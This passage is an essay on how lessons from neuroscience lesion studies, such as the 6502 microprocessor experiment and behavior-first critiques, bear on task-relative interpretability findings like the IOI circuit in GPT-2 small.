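# What Neuroscience Teaches About Task-Relative Explanations of Neural Networks

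## Tasks, lesions and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining, and often altering, its internal computations. Neuroscientists have studied brains in much the same way for far longer. In both fields, researchers typically pick a task, disturb one part of the system, and treat a drop in performance as evidence of what that part does. Neuroscientists have long argued about how much such a result reflects the brain itself and how much it reflects the task and the type of damage. Those arguments are also relevant to language models.

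Suppose a stroke destroys a patch of someone's left frontal lobe, and the patient can still follow a conversation well but can barely produce a sentence. A neurologist will suspect that the patch serves speech production. Such damage is called a *lesion*, a term also used when researchers deliberately silence a brain region in a laboratory animal or a transistor on a chip. The neurologist infers the damaged part's function from a disturbance (the stroke) and a lower score (few sentences) on a task (speaking).

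Network researchers use an *ablation* in place of a stroke. While the network processes an input, they overwrite the output of one part, its *activation*, with another value and then look at the final answer. The most studied case comes from GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave it unfinished sentences, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and looked for the parts that lead it to continue with "Mary". The task is called *indirect object identification* (IOI) because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object.

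Wang and colleagues scored the answer by the *logit difference*, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw number a language model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, before it converts these numbers into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over more than 100,000 prompts. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John", because the ratio of the two probabilities is e raised to the logit difference.

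### What a finding depends on

Suppose that ablating some part of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference. The full finding is that component X matters for task T, on inputs D, under intervention I, as measured by score m. A *component* is any part of the network that the researcher treats as a unit. A finding is *task-relative* if it holds for one such combination and may fail when one of the terms changes. The short version, "this component finds the indirect object", leaves out D, I and m, so readers can easily mistake it for a general fact about the component.

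"GPT-2 small can do IOI" evidently covers several claims, and the scoring method alone can change the model's accuracy a good deal. Wang and colleagues counted how often the model preferred the right name to the wrong one, and got 99.3 percent. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, had the model generate its own continuation, and it was right 92 percent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent. The prompts also differed somewhat, so scoring doesn't explain the whole gap.

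Inputs matter for a similar reason. A *task* here is an input-output job that a researcher chooses and represents by a set of prompts and a score. *Behavior* is whatever the system does, and a task samples only part of it. Wang and colleagues built their IOI prompts from 15 sentence templates, each with the subject's name twice and the other name once. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name, such as "Mary had a good day," the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23 and the model scored the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time. Adding a sentence that repeated the subject's name did not hurt performance. GPT-2 small's behavior on stories with two names is therefore broader than the IOI task, and less reliable than its performance on that task suggests.

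A part is *necessary* for a behavior if the behavior fails without it, and *sufficient* if the part alone produces the behavior. Neither property implies the other. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer. Each is sufficient but not necessary, so a researcher who removes one sees no change and may wrongly conclude that it is irrelevant. When two parts must both work, the behavior fails if either is removed, though neither is sufficient.

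### Mechanisms and levels

Knowing that a part matters is not enough for an explanation. In the life sciences, an explanation usually describes a *mechanism*. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function "in virtue of its component parts, component operations, and their organization", and whose parts work together to produce one or more phenomena. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this definition among the three most cited. Their example is the heart, where chambers contract and valves stop blood from flowing back, and these operations must be timed correctly for the heart to move blood.

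On this definition, the parts of a mechanism are those that help produce the phenomenon of interest, so researchers must choose the phenomenon before they can identify the parts. A heart diced into small cubes has parts in a sense, but no cube does anything that helps explain pumping. The explanation must also include the conditions under which the phenomenon occurs. Yeast cells ferment only when glucose and the molecule ADP are present and oxygen is absent, so a biologist who never varied the oxygen would have an incomplete account of fermentation. Bechtel and Abrahamsen mention several methods for finding the parts, including inhibiting a component to see the effect on the whole, as lesion studies do, and recording conditions inside the mechanism while it runs.

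Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply this literature to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They point out that ablation studies already depend on behavior, because researchers infer what a component does from the change in the model's output. They also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, because the best division depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control.

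David Marr, who studied vision, held that a full account of an information-processing system needs three levels of description. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why, the *algorithmic* level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's *Vision* (1982) compares a formula for filtering an image, a piece of retina that roughly computes it, and a silicon chip built for the same purpose. The three are alike at the most general level of description but have little else in common.

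For IOI, the computational description might be "return the name that occurs only once". At least two algorithms fit this description. One removes every repeated name and returns what is left, and another counts how often each name occurs and returns the one with the lowest count. They always agree on the 15 templates, so no score on those prompts can distinguish them. Ablation is meant to help, but it acts at the level of implementation, while the task is described at the computational level. Researchers want to know the algorithm, which lies between these levels, and identifying it takes a further inference.

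*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) places mechanistic interpretability at this middle level and compares it with cognitive science. It also notes that interpretability researchers have a large advantage because they can measure and manipulate every variable in a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain. An ablation directly changes only the chosen activation, and the change does not carry over to the next run.

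### The transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a *transformer*, the type of network that underlies most current language models. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers, a vector, and then works on these vectors layer by layer. The running vector at a given position is the *residual stream*. Components read from it, compute something, and add the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state of the stream after layer L as a sum:

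h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

Here h(0) is the vector that encodes the original token, and each bracket holds what one layer added. Attn stands for that layer's *attention heads*, which move information between positions. At each token, a head computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then uses them to add a mixture of information from those positions to the stream. MLP stands for *multi-layer perceptron*, a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

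Because outputs add up, a component in layer 9 can directly read what a component in layer 2 wrote. A researcher can therefore draw the network as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one that reads its output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) uses the same picture to adapt Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition to networks, describing a mechanism as a directed graph of interacting components. A *circuit* is a small subgraph that researchers claim produces a particular behavior.

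### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with another value, and the simplest choice is zero. Wang and colleagues found *zero ablation* noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant, so setting that output to zero disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the task.

*Mean ablation* replaces the component's activation with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set. A name occurs twice in every IOI prompt, so averaging over IOI prompts would have preserved information about this repetition, which is useful for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names and no repetition.

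A third option, *resampling ablation*, takes the activation from a run on one other prompt. Its advantage is that the network actually produces this value, whereas an average may be unrealistic. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle. Their mean is at the center, where no actual activation falls.

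Resampling is one use of *activation patching*, which copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The method uses a *clean* prompt, which elicits the behavior, and a *corrupted* prompt, which differs in the detail under study. For the sentence about Mary and John, the corrupted prompt could be "When Anna and Peter went to the store, David gave a drink to". It has the same structure and its tokens align with those of the clean prompt, but no name repeats, so there is no right answer.

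The procedure takes three runs. The researcher first runs the clean prompt and stores every activation, then does the same with the corrupted prompt. The third run is patched, by either noising or denoising. In *noising*, the model processes the clean prompt, but the researcher replaces one head's activation with its activation from the corrupted run. If the logit difference falls from, say, 3.5 to 2.0, the head was to some degree necessary. In *denoising*, the model processes the corrupted prompt, but the researcher gives the head its activation from the clean run. Neither Mary nor John appears in the corrupted prompt, so the difference between their logits starts near zero. If it rises to, say, 0.9, the head's clean activation was sufficient to restore part of the behavior. The two tests should disagree sharply when two circuits work in parallel, because noising one of them changes nothing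 while denoising it restores the answer.

The terms "mean ablation" and "resampling" only partly describe the intervention I. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that define an ablation. Besides the replacement value, the researcher chooses how finely to divide the network; whether to ablate nodes, single edges or whole paths; which token positions to ablate; in which direction to ablate; and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies compared in the paper made all six choices the same way.

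### A circuit and how researchers find one

Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI has 26 attention heads in seven classes. In their account, *duplicate token heads* detect at the second "John" that this name has occurred before, and where. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces the attention that *name mover heads* give to "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Of the other four classes, two help to detect the repetition, one pushes against the right answer, and one consists of backup name movers, which take over only after the regular ones are ablated.

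Patching showed Wang and colleagues which heads mattered, but not that the name movers copy names. To test that, they looked at where the heads attend and checked whether a head's weights, applied to a name, raise the logit of the same name. For each of the three name movers, the input name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The labels therefore rest on more than a drop in task performance, unlike some functions that researchers have assigned to brain regions or network components. The account leaves out the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues never ablated them as part of testing the circuit, and when they separately removed all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

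By 2023 there were enough studies of this kind for others to describe a common procedure. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide it into three steps. First, the researcher observes a behavior, builds a dataset of prompts that reproduces it, and chooses a metric. Second, the researcher chooses a level of detail, such as heads and MLP blocks or individual neurons, and represents the network as a graph at that level. Third, the researcher runs many patching experiments to remove as many components and connections from the graph as possible. Researchers then repeat the process with slightly different prompts or another level of detail until the explanation satisfies them, which is a loose stopping rule. T, D and m are all chosen before the patching starts.

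Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backward, cutting one edge at a time by feeding it activations from corrupted prompts. If the cut changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge. In their example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the network's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. It did less well in some other settings, and the results depended heavily on the corrupted prompts.

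Researchers still use the workflow, but a newer line of work traces how a model reaches its output on one particular prompt. Barez and colleagues distinguish this newer work from *capability circuit discovery*, which follows the workflow and uses a dataset of queries to define the capability.

### Faithfulness

Once researchers have a circuit, they want to know how much of the network's performance it preserves. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure the score again. The usual formula for this *faithfulness* is the one that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used:

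faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m(C) is the score with only the circuit C intact, m(full) the score of the whole network, and m(empty) the score with every component ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 3.3 for the circuit, 4.0 for the whole network and 0.5 with every component ablated. Then faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80. A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network, and 1 means it matches the whole network. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that lower the score.

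The empty circuit's score, m(empty), depends on the kind of ablation. With mean ablation, for example, the averages may still contain general information about the task, and m(empty) measures how well the network performs with that information alone. If m(empty) were 2.0 in the example and the other two scores stayed the same, faithfulness would drop to 0.65. Other definitions have no such baseline. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the network's score and the circuit's, which was 0.46 out of 3.56, and concluded that their circuit reached 87 percent of the model's performance. By that method, the circuit in the example would get 82.5 percent instead of 80, so percentages from different studies need checking before anyone compares them.

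A circuit's size also matters, because the entire network always scores 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from a thousandth of the edges to all of them. High faithfulness also does not show that the circuit contains everything the network uses. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller IOI circuit without the backup heads and the heads that oppose the answer. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full network's, closer than that of the larger circuit they proposed. But when they ablated further heads in both the small circuit and the full network, the circuit's logit difference fell much further than the network's.

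## The view that methods must first prove themselves: the microprocessor study

Wang and colleagues could compare their proposed IOI circuit's score with the full network's, but they had no blueprint to check its 26 heads against, because nobody designed GPT-2 small to find indirect objects in a particular way. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, the computer scientist Eric Jonas describes a kind of circle in which researchers can't test their analysis methods because they lack the data, and can't tell whether the data would be useful because they can't test the methods.

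Jonas and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording tried to escape the circularity by studying a machine that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied the standard methods of neuroscience to an old computer chip. They hold that a method should work on a system like this before anyone relies on it for brains.

The idea behind the microprocessor study came from Yuri Lazebnik, a cancer biologist who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. According to the summary in Unsupervised Thinking's *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2019), the biologists in Lazebnik's paper describe what the radio's parts look like, destroy some of them, and announce which ones the radio needs. They might take many identical radios, shoot them with metal particles at short range, and note which damaged parts go with which faults. Lazebnik's own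 test of whether someone understands a radio was whether they can repair a broken one.

Others had similar thoughts. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and picks out the few with a specific video output problem. The damage in these machines overlaps at the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but still has no idea how the computer works. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, suggested asking what it means to understand trained artificial networks, where researchers know every connection and every training example.

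### The chip and its three games

The chip is the MOS 6502, released in 1975. A nearly identical version ran the Atari Video Game System. The Visual6502 group had dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring. Their map contains 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The group inferred another 1,018 transistors of a second type, which the study does not count. A simulator based on the map reproduces the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete wiring diagram, a complete recording, and the ability to damage any single part without touching its neighbors.

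For behaviors, Jonas and Kording used the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played them, because the simulator ran about 1,000 clock cycles per second, which is much too slow for play, and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware that handles the joystick. They simulated ten seconds of each game and recorded only what the chip does while a game starts up.

They also specified in advance what a good explanation would look like, since computer science students learn it in their first courses. The 6502 repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out. Suppose the instruction is to add the contents of registers A and B, which are small stores that hold one byte each. The decoder then activates the *arithmetic logic unit*, which adds the two numbers, and the next instruction may send the result back to memory.

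This account contains further accounts of the parts. The arithmetic unit has an adder for whole bytes, built from one-bit adders. A one-bit adder takes two bits and a carry from the previous column. Its sum is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and its carry is 1 if at least two of them are. For example, 1 + 1 with no carry gives a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, just as 5 + 5 in decimal gives 0 and carries 1. Each one-bit adder consists of logic gates, which are each made of a few transistors.

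A transistor's role can be described without mentioning a game. It might be "part of the carry for the third bit", and that stays true whichever program is running.

### The lesions

Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. The results were as follows:

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
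| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one too many, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.) Removing any one of about 5 percent of the transistors stopped only one of the three games. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a transistor that matters for one game and not for another is unlikely to show the same pattern across further games. A neuroscientist who found such a pattern in a brain would be tempted to name the parts after the task, which Jonas and Kording illustrate by suggesting that there may be a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor.

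In the preprint of *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2016) wrote that one might conclude the transistors are "uniquely responsible" for a game. They changed this to "uniquely necessary" in the published paper, which is closer to what a lesion can show, though "uniquely" still depends on the study using only three games.

The finding can be described by its task, inputs, intervention and score. The task is to start a game. The inputs are one run per game, because the chip is deterministic and no player varies anything. Jonas and Kording "lesioned" a transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. This would have no effect on a transistor that is on throughout start-up anyway, and switching transistors permanently off would probably have produced a different list. The score is whether the system draws the first frame of the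 game, so a lesion that garbled every later frame would count as harmless.

It would be as wrong to call the 1,565 transistors in the top row useless as to call the 186 specialized. Some of the 1,565 may serve instructions that none of the three games uses while starting up.

### A toy chip

A much smaller chip shows how a part can look specialized. It has four parts: a clock that keeps everything in step, an adder that adds two numbers, a comparator that checks whether two numbers are equal, and a shifter that doubles a binary number by moving its digits one place to the left (0011, or 3, becomes 0110, or 6).

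A researcher runs two games on this chip. Maze uses the adder to move the player and the comparator to detect walls. Shooter uses the adder to keep the score and the shifter to double the points for a bonus. Both need the clock. The researcher removes one part at a time and finds that the clock and the adder are essential to both games, while the comparator matters only for Maze and the shifter only for Shooter. The chip appears to have two general parts, plus one part for Maze and one for Shooter.

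Then someone supplies a third game, Match, in which a number keeps doubling until it equals a target. Match needs the clock, the shifter and the comparator, but it never adds.

| Part removed | Maze | Shooter | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | stops | stops | stops |
| Adder | stops | stops | runs |
| Comparator | stops | runs | stops |
| Shifter | runs | stops | stops |

The chip has not changed, but it no longer appears to have a Maze part or a Shooter part, and the adder no longer looks essential to everything.

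Testing only a few tasks will tend to make shared parts look specific to one task. If each game uses a given part with probability one half, independently of the other games, the chance that the part matters for exactly one of three games is 3 × (1/2)³, or 37.5 percent. With ten games, the chance is 10 × (1/2)¹⁰, about 1 percent. These exact figures don't carry over to the 6502, because the real games are far from independent, with 1,560 transistors that matter for all of them.

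Which parts of the chip are necessary for a game also depends on how the programmer wrote it. If Shooter doubled the bonus by adding the points to themselves instead of shifting them, players would notice no difference, but the shifter would no longer be necessary for the game.

### Tuning, causality and reduction

The study used several methods besides lesions, and they did about as badly. In neuroscience, a *tuning curve* plots how often a neuron fires against some property of what the animal sees or does. Jonas and Kording treated a transistor switching from off to on as a neuron firing, and plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. But Jonas and Kording know from the chip's design that none of the five they display is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning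 probably reflects differences between stages of the game, which also happen to differ in brightness.

*Granger causality* is a way to guess from recordings alone whether one signal influences another. The researcher predicts a signal from its own past, then checks whether adding the second signal's past improves the prediction. Jonas and Kording applied it to the average activity of several regions of the chip. The method correctly showed that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip collects the results of arithmetic. But it also indicated communication during Donkey Kong between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall. Someone without the blueprint could not have told which of the influences it detected were real.

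The study used *dimensionality reduction* to condense the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six signals that together approximate it. Some of the six followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. The clock and the read-write signal are both real and important variables in the chip. Neuroscientists who find a similar match in a brain often take it as a sign that the brain uses the variable, and here that would have been correct. But knowing that the chip has a clock does little to explain how it executes an instruction.

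Jonas and Kording chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, and they identified the signals by comparing them with 25 that they already knew. So they had more help applying the method to the chip than they would have with a brain.

### The two remedies

Jonas and Kording first propose that researchers find tasks that isolate one computation. If the processor had performed the same mathematical operation at every step, they write, the lesions could have been more informative. On the toy chip, this would mean replacing Shooter with a program that only doubles numbers. With every part in place, the program turns 3, 5 and 12 into 6, 10 and 24. If the numbers come out unchanged once the shifter is removed, researchers can infer from the error what the shifter does, which they could not do from seeing Shooter stop.

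Jonas and Kording didn't run simpler, custom code on the 6502, though they note that this may become possible. They chose whole games partly because neuroscientists have no such option with animals. It is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to find a behavior that uses only one aspect of the brain. The study therefore shows only that lesioning the chip and scoring the effect on whole games doesn't reveal how the chip works. Lesions combined with well-chosen programs might do much better. Jonas and Kording evidently think so, since they describe what they tested as the "naïve use" of these methods.

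Kording went through the methods one by one in the slides for a 2016 talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?* He wrote that lesions could work if researchers both activated and inactivated parts and chose the stimulation so that its effects stay sparse. Tuning curves would need many programs, so that researchers could relate activity to instructions instead of pixels. Dimensionality reduction would need far more data and more varied states. For Granger causality and the analysis of rhythms, he wrote "No idea!"

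The second remedy is to check methods on systems that people already understand. Jonas and Kording want to use the 6502 microprocessor to screen methods, because they think a good idea for understanding the brain should also help with a processor. A method that wrongly identifies a transistor as specific to Donkey Kong does need fixing. But requiring every method for studying brains to work on the 6502 may be too strict, because some methods may rely on features that brains have and chips lack.

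Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that methods should be tested but gives a more careful criterion for the test system. The system must not violate the method's assumptions, but it need not work like a brain. Lindsay prefers artificial neural networks to a microprocessor because they share more basic properties with brains, such as units that compute weighted sums of their inputs.

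Lindsay also sees a danger in knowing the answer beforehand, because it can lead researchers to credit a method with a discovery that they partly owe to what they already knew. The six hand-picked signals seem to be a mild case of this. Lindsay would rather use trained networks whose algorithm nobody knows, derive a hypothesis with the method, and then test it with new experiments. (Networks with known workings, the other option, have a literature of their own.)

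### Ten seconds without a player

The study divided neuroscientists before it was in print. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), when Jonas presented it at an MIT workshop, some listeners said they had the same idea ten years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man.

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) made two objections in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, which argues more broadly for studying behavior first. One is that ten seconds of activity with no player is a mere "stimulus-response". They reserve the word "behavior" for adaptive activity, the kind that helps an animal survive. The other is that Jonas and Kording tested no hypothesis about behavior, so even a complete record of a full game with a human player would have taught them little. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study how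 the figures move, how the score changes and how the screen responds to the joystick, then ask how the chip does these things.

Jonas and Kording concede that their behaviors were passive, since no one was playing the games. This probably matters less than it seems. With a player, the games would run more of their code, and some transistors would move from one row of the lesion table to another. The 186 might become 100 or 300, but none of them would be a Donkey Kong transistor, because the chip has no transistors dedicated to a single game.

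The objection about hypotheses is more serious, and I think it is right about the lesion study as an experiment, because "does the game start?" is hardly a question about how anything works. I am less sure that the engineer's approach would have met Jonas and Kording's standard. An analysis of Donkey Kong would yield barrels, ladders, a score and the rules that connect them. These all belong to the program, which could run on a chip with quite a different design. The engineer would also need a theory of computers to get from there to fetching and decoding. Jonas and Kording similarly remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors have them.

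Krakauer and colleagues cite the microprocessor study as evidence for their own claim that intervening in a system and recording from it are different from understanding how information flows through it.

### Software on a general-purpose chip

Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News. A microprocessor can run any number of programs, and its software is separate from its hardware. According to Sejnowski, the brain's software is its hardware, which changes whenever the animal learns something.

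Probably the most damaging objection to the lesion result is that whatever distinguishes Donkey Kong from Pitfall is in the game's code, which the chip reads from memory, and not in the 3,510 transistors. A search for game-specific transistors was therefore bound to fail, however good the method. In a brain, experience changes the connections that a lesion destroys, so a region could be specialized for one task, and a lesion could reveal it. A trained language model is closer to the brain in this respect, because its weights hold what it has learned and there is no separate program apart from whatever the prompt supplies.

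But the objection also makes the result useful in one way. The chip is known to contain no game-specific transistors, yet the lesions produced 186 candidates, so the method yields false positives when the tasks are few and complex. The result can't be used to estimate how many of the specialized regions reported in the neuroscience literature are false positives, because brains do have some specialized regions.

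Sejnowski also pointed out that brains are highly redundant, with several circuits able to take over when others fail. The 6502 seems to have little redundancy, judging by the 1,560 transistors whose loss stops everything. But redundancy makes lesions harder to interpret, as in Wang and colleagues' hypothetical example of two parallel circuits, so this difference does not make lesion studies more reliable in brains.

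In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster argues that lesions may be more informative in brains than in computers, because they tend to change behavior subtly, while a computer either runs or crashes. He cites a study of larval zebrafish in which Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons whose activity correlated with swimming. The effects varied a lot. Some lesions made the fish swim less vigorously, as expected, but after damage to an area thought to support swimming, the fish swam more often. The contrast with the chip is partly an artifact of how Jonas and Kording measured its behavior. They recorded only whether a first frame appeared, and a finer score, such as the share of correct pixels, might have shown subtle effects on the chip as well.

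More constructively, Benster points out that Jonas and Kording never tried stimulation. A researcher could vary the voltages at a single transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a handful of transistors and discover the logic gates, then move on to an adder. With the wiring diagram, this might eventually reveal the hierarchy that an engineer would recognize. But the researcher would have to know which transistors belong together at each step. Engineers know where the adder ends, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of this kind, as Benster acknowledges.

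### Kording's later views

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that a trained network has a compact description. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well. A network that plays Go or recognizes objects has absorbed a large amount of detail from its training, and this detail may not be compressible. The code that trains the network, by contrast, fits on a few screens. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how brains learn instead of how they work once they have learned. They don't rule out understanding trained networks, and suggest trying to do so "in tight analogy with microprocessors".

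If they are right, the 6502 is an easier test than it looked in 2017. Its designers organized it into named modules, so a good explanation certainly exists, and a method that fails on the chip is at fault. If a method fails to find a neat algorithm in a trained network, however, the network may not contain one.

The other direction is to collect complete data. In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), with Kording as last author, propose to reverse engineer the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* as engineers would a chip. Researchers would stimulate its neurons, singly and in combination, while recording from all the others. From many such experiments they would estimate how each neuron's output depends on its inputs, and then combine the results into a simulation of the whole animal. They argue that researchers can't get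 this information from behavior alone, because many different neuronal properties can produce the same behavior. They also hope to learn from the worm how easily researchers can draw wrong conclusions from partial recordings, which would extend the 2017 study's program to a living animal.

Boyden and Kording (2025) go further in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, an essay for The Transmitter. They write that there are so many possible hypotheses about the brain that almost all of them are wrong, and that testing one in isolation rarely leads to understanding the mechanism. Jonas had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the chip. In 2016 he told Science News that the results should be taken as a warning against collecting large datasets without theories to guide the experiments, and that the field should push toward testable theories.

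There is some tension between the worm project and the microprocessor study. Jonas and Kording began with the chip's complete wiring, the exact behavior of every transistor and a simulation that ran the games, which is roughly what the worm project aims to end with. They held that having all this did not yet mean they understood the chip. Haspel and colleagues offer a partial answer. They note that some neuroscientists count the ability to simulate a system as understanding it, and they describe the simulation as a first step, after which researchers would experiment on the simulated worm and interpret its dynamics in terms such as memory and decision-making. But Jonas and Kording's 2017 lesions were also experiments on a simulation. Researchers who study GPT-2 small already have this complete access, and they still have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

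## The view that behavior comes first

Krakauer and colleagues hold that researchers should study behavior first and use it to choose their experiments. Researchers should work out what problem an animal solves, and what steps it might use to solve it, before looking for the neurons responsible. When the paper came out in 2017, neuroscientists had recently gained several powerful tools, including *optogenetics*, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on and off. Krakauer and colleagues worried that researchers were choosing questions to suit the tools and adding behavior as an afterthought.

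According to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, most psychologists probably found the message obvious, while neuroscientists immediately began arguing about it on Twitter and in journal clubs.

### Many patterns, one behavior

The argument starts from the fact that neural activity and behavior do not match up one to one. Different circuits can produce the same behavior, which biologists call *degeneracy* and philosophers call *multiple realizability*. One circuit can also serve several behaviors. Krakauer said on Jim Rutt's podcast in 2026, in *EP 339 John Krakauer on Why Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, that the same neuron in the motor cortex might fire when he moves a finger and when he moves his whole arm.

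Both facts limit what a lesion can show. Suppose a researcher silences a circuit and a mouse stops reaching for food. Another mouse might use a different circuit to reach, and the silenced circuit might also serve grooming. So the result supports neither "mice use this circuit to reach" nor "this circuit is for reaching". The same difficulty arises in language models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports distinctly different circuits in GPT-2 for IOI prompts that differ in the order of the names.

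A brain can also produce many more patterns of activity than the animal ever uses, so a laboratory task may evoke patterns that play no part in natural behavior. Krakauer compares this to hammering in a nail with an iPhone. The phone can do the job, but studying how it hammers would be a poor way to learn what phones are for.

Krakauer and colleagues therefore want tasks that resemble what the animal does in the wild. Rodents, for example, run when a hawk dives toward them but don't react to birds of similar size that fly straight over. Researchers who showed mice only shapes passing overhead might conclude that mice can't recognize predators.

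### What a causal result explains

Suppose the task is well chosen, and the researcher finds a circuit that is necessary and sufficient for the behavior. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as a causal claim. They object to the common next step of saying that the circuit "underlies" or "mediates" the behavior, because this sounds like an explanation but only repeats the causal claim. They call such verbs *filler terms*, an idea they take from the philosopher Carl Craver, and list nearly twenty, from "regulates" to "plays a role in".

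One test is whether the finding would help someone program a robot to do the same thing. Learning only that a circuit "underlies" reaching, or that 26 heads "mediate" IOI, would not help. Wang and colleagues' account of IOI does much better, because a programmer could use it to write code that detects a repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one.

*Mirror neurons* show how an interpretation can be mistaken for a result. These cells in a monkey's premotor cortex fire both when the monkey performs an action, such as picking up an apple, and when it sees another individual do so. Many researchers concluded that the cells let the monkey understand the other individual's intentions, although the experiments didn't separately test the monkey's understanding through its behavior. Krakauer and colleagues add that understanding belongs to the whole animal, so it makes little sense to attribute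 it to a single neuron. Calling a network component a "deception head" because it is active when the model writes falsehoods carries the same risk.

Marr had made a similar point about levels. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand a bird's flight by studying only feathers. Krakauer and colleagues add that a computer simulation can reproduce flocking with a few simple rules, such as "steer to average heading of neighbors", a rule that nobody could find by dissecting a bird.

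### Sound localization in owls and gerbils

An owl hunting in the dark must work out whether a sound came from the left or the right. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. Behavioral experiments in the 1930s established that this time difference matters for locating sounds, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recount in a paper on what interpretability researchers can learn from neuroscience.

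In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for locating a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. In it, each ear sends its signal to a row of cells along nerve fibers that delay it by different amounts, and each cell responds most when signals from both ears arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds before the right, the cell whose left fiber adds 100 microseconds more delay than its right fiber fires most. For a sound from straight ahead, the cell with equal delays fires most. The position of the most active cell in the row corresponds to the direction of the sound.

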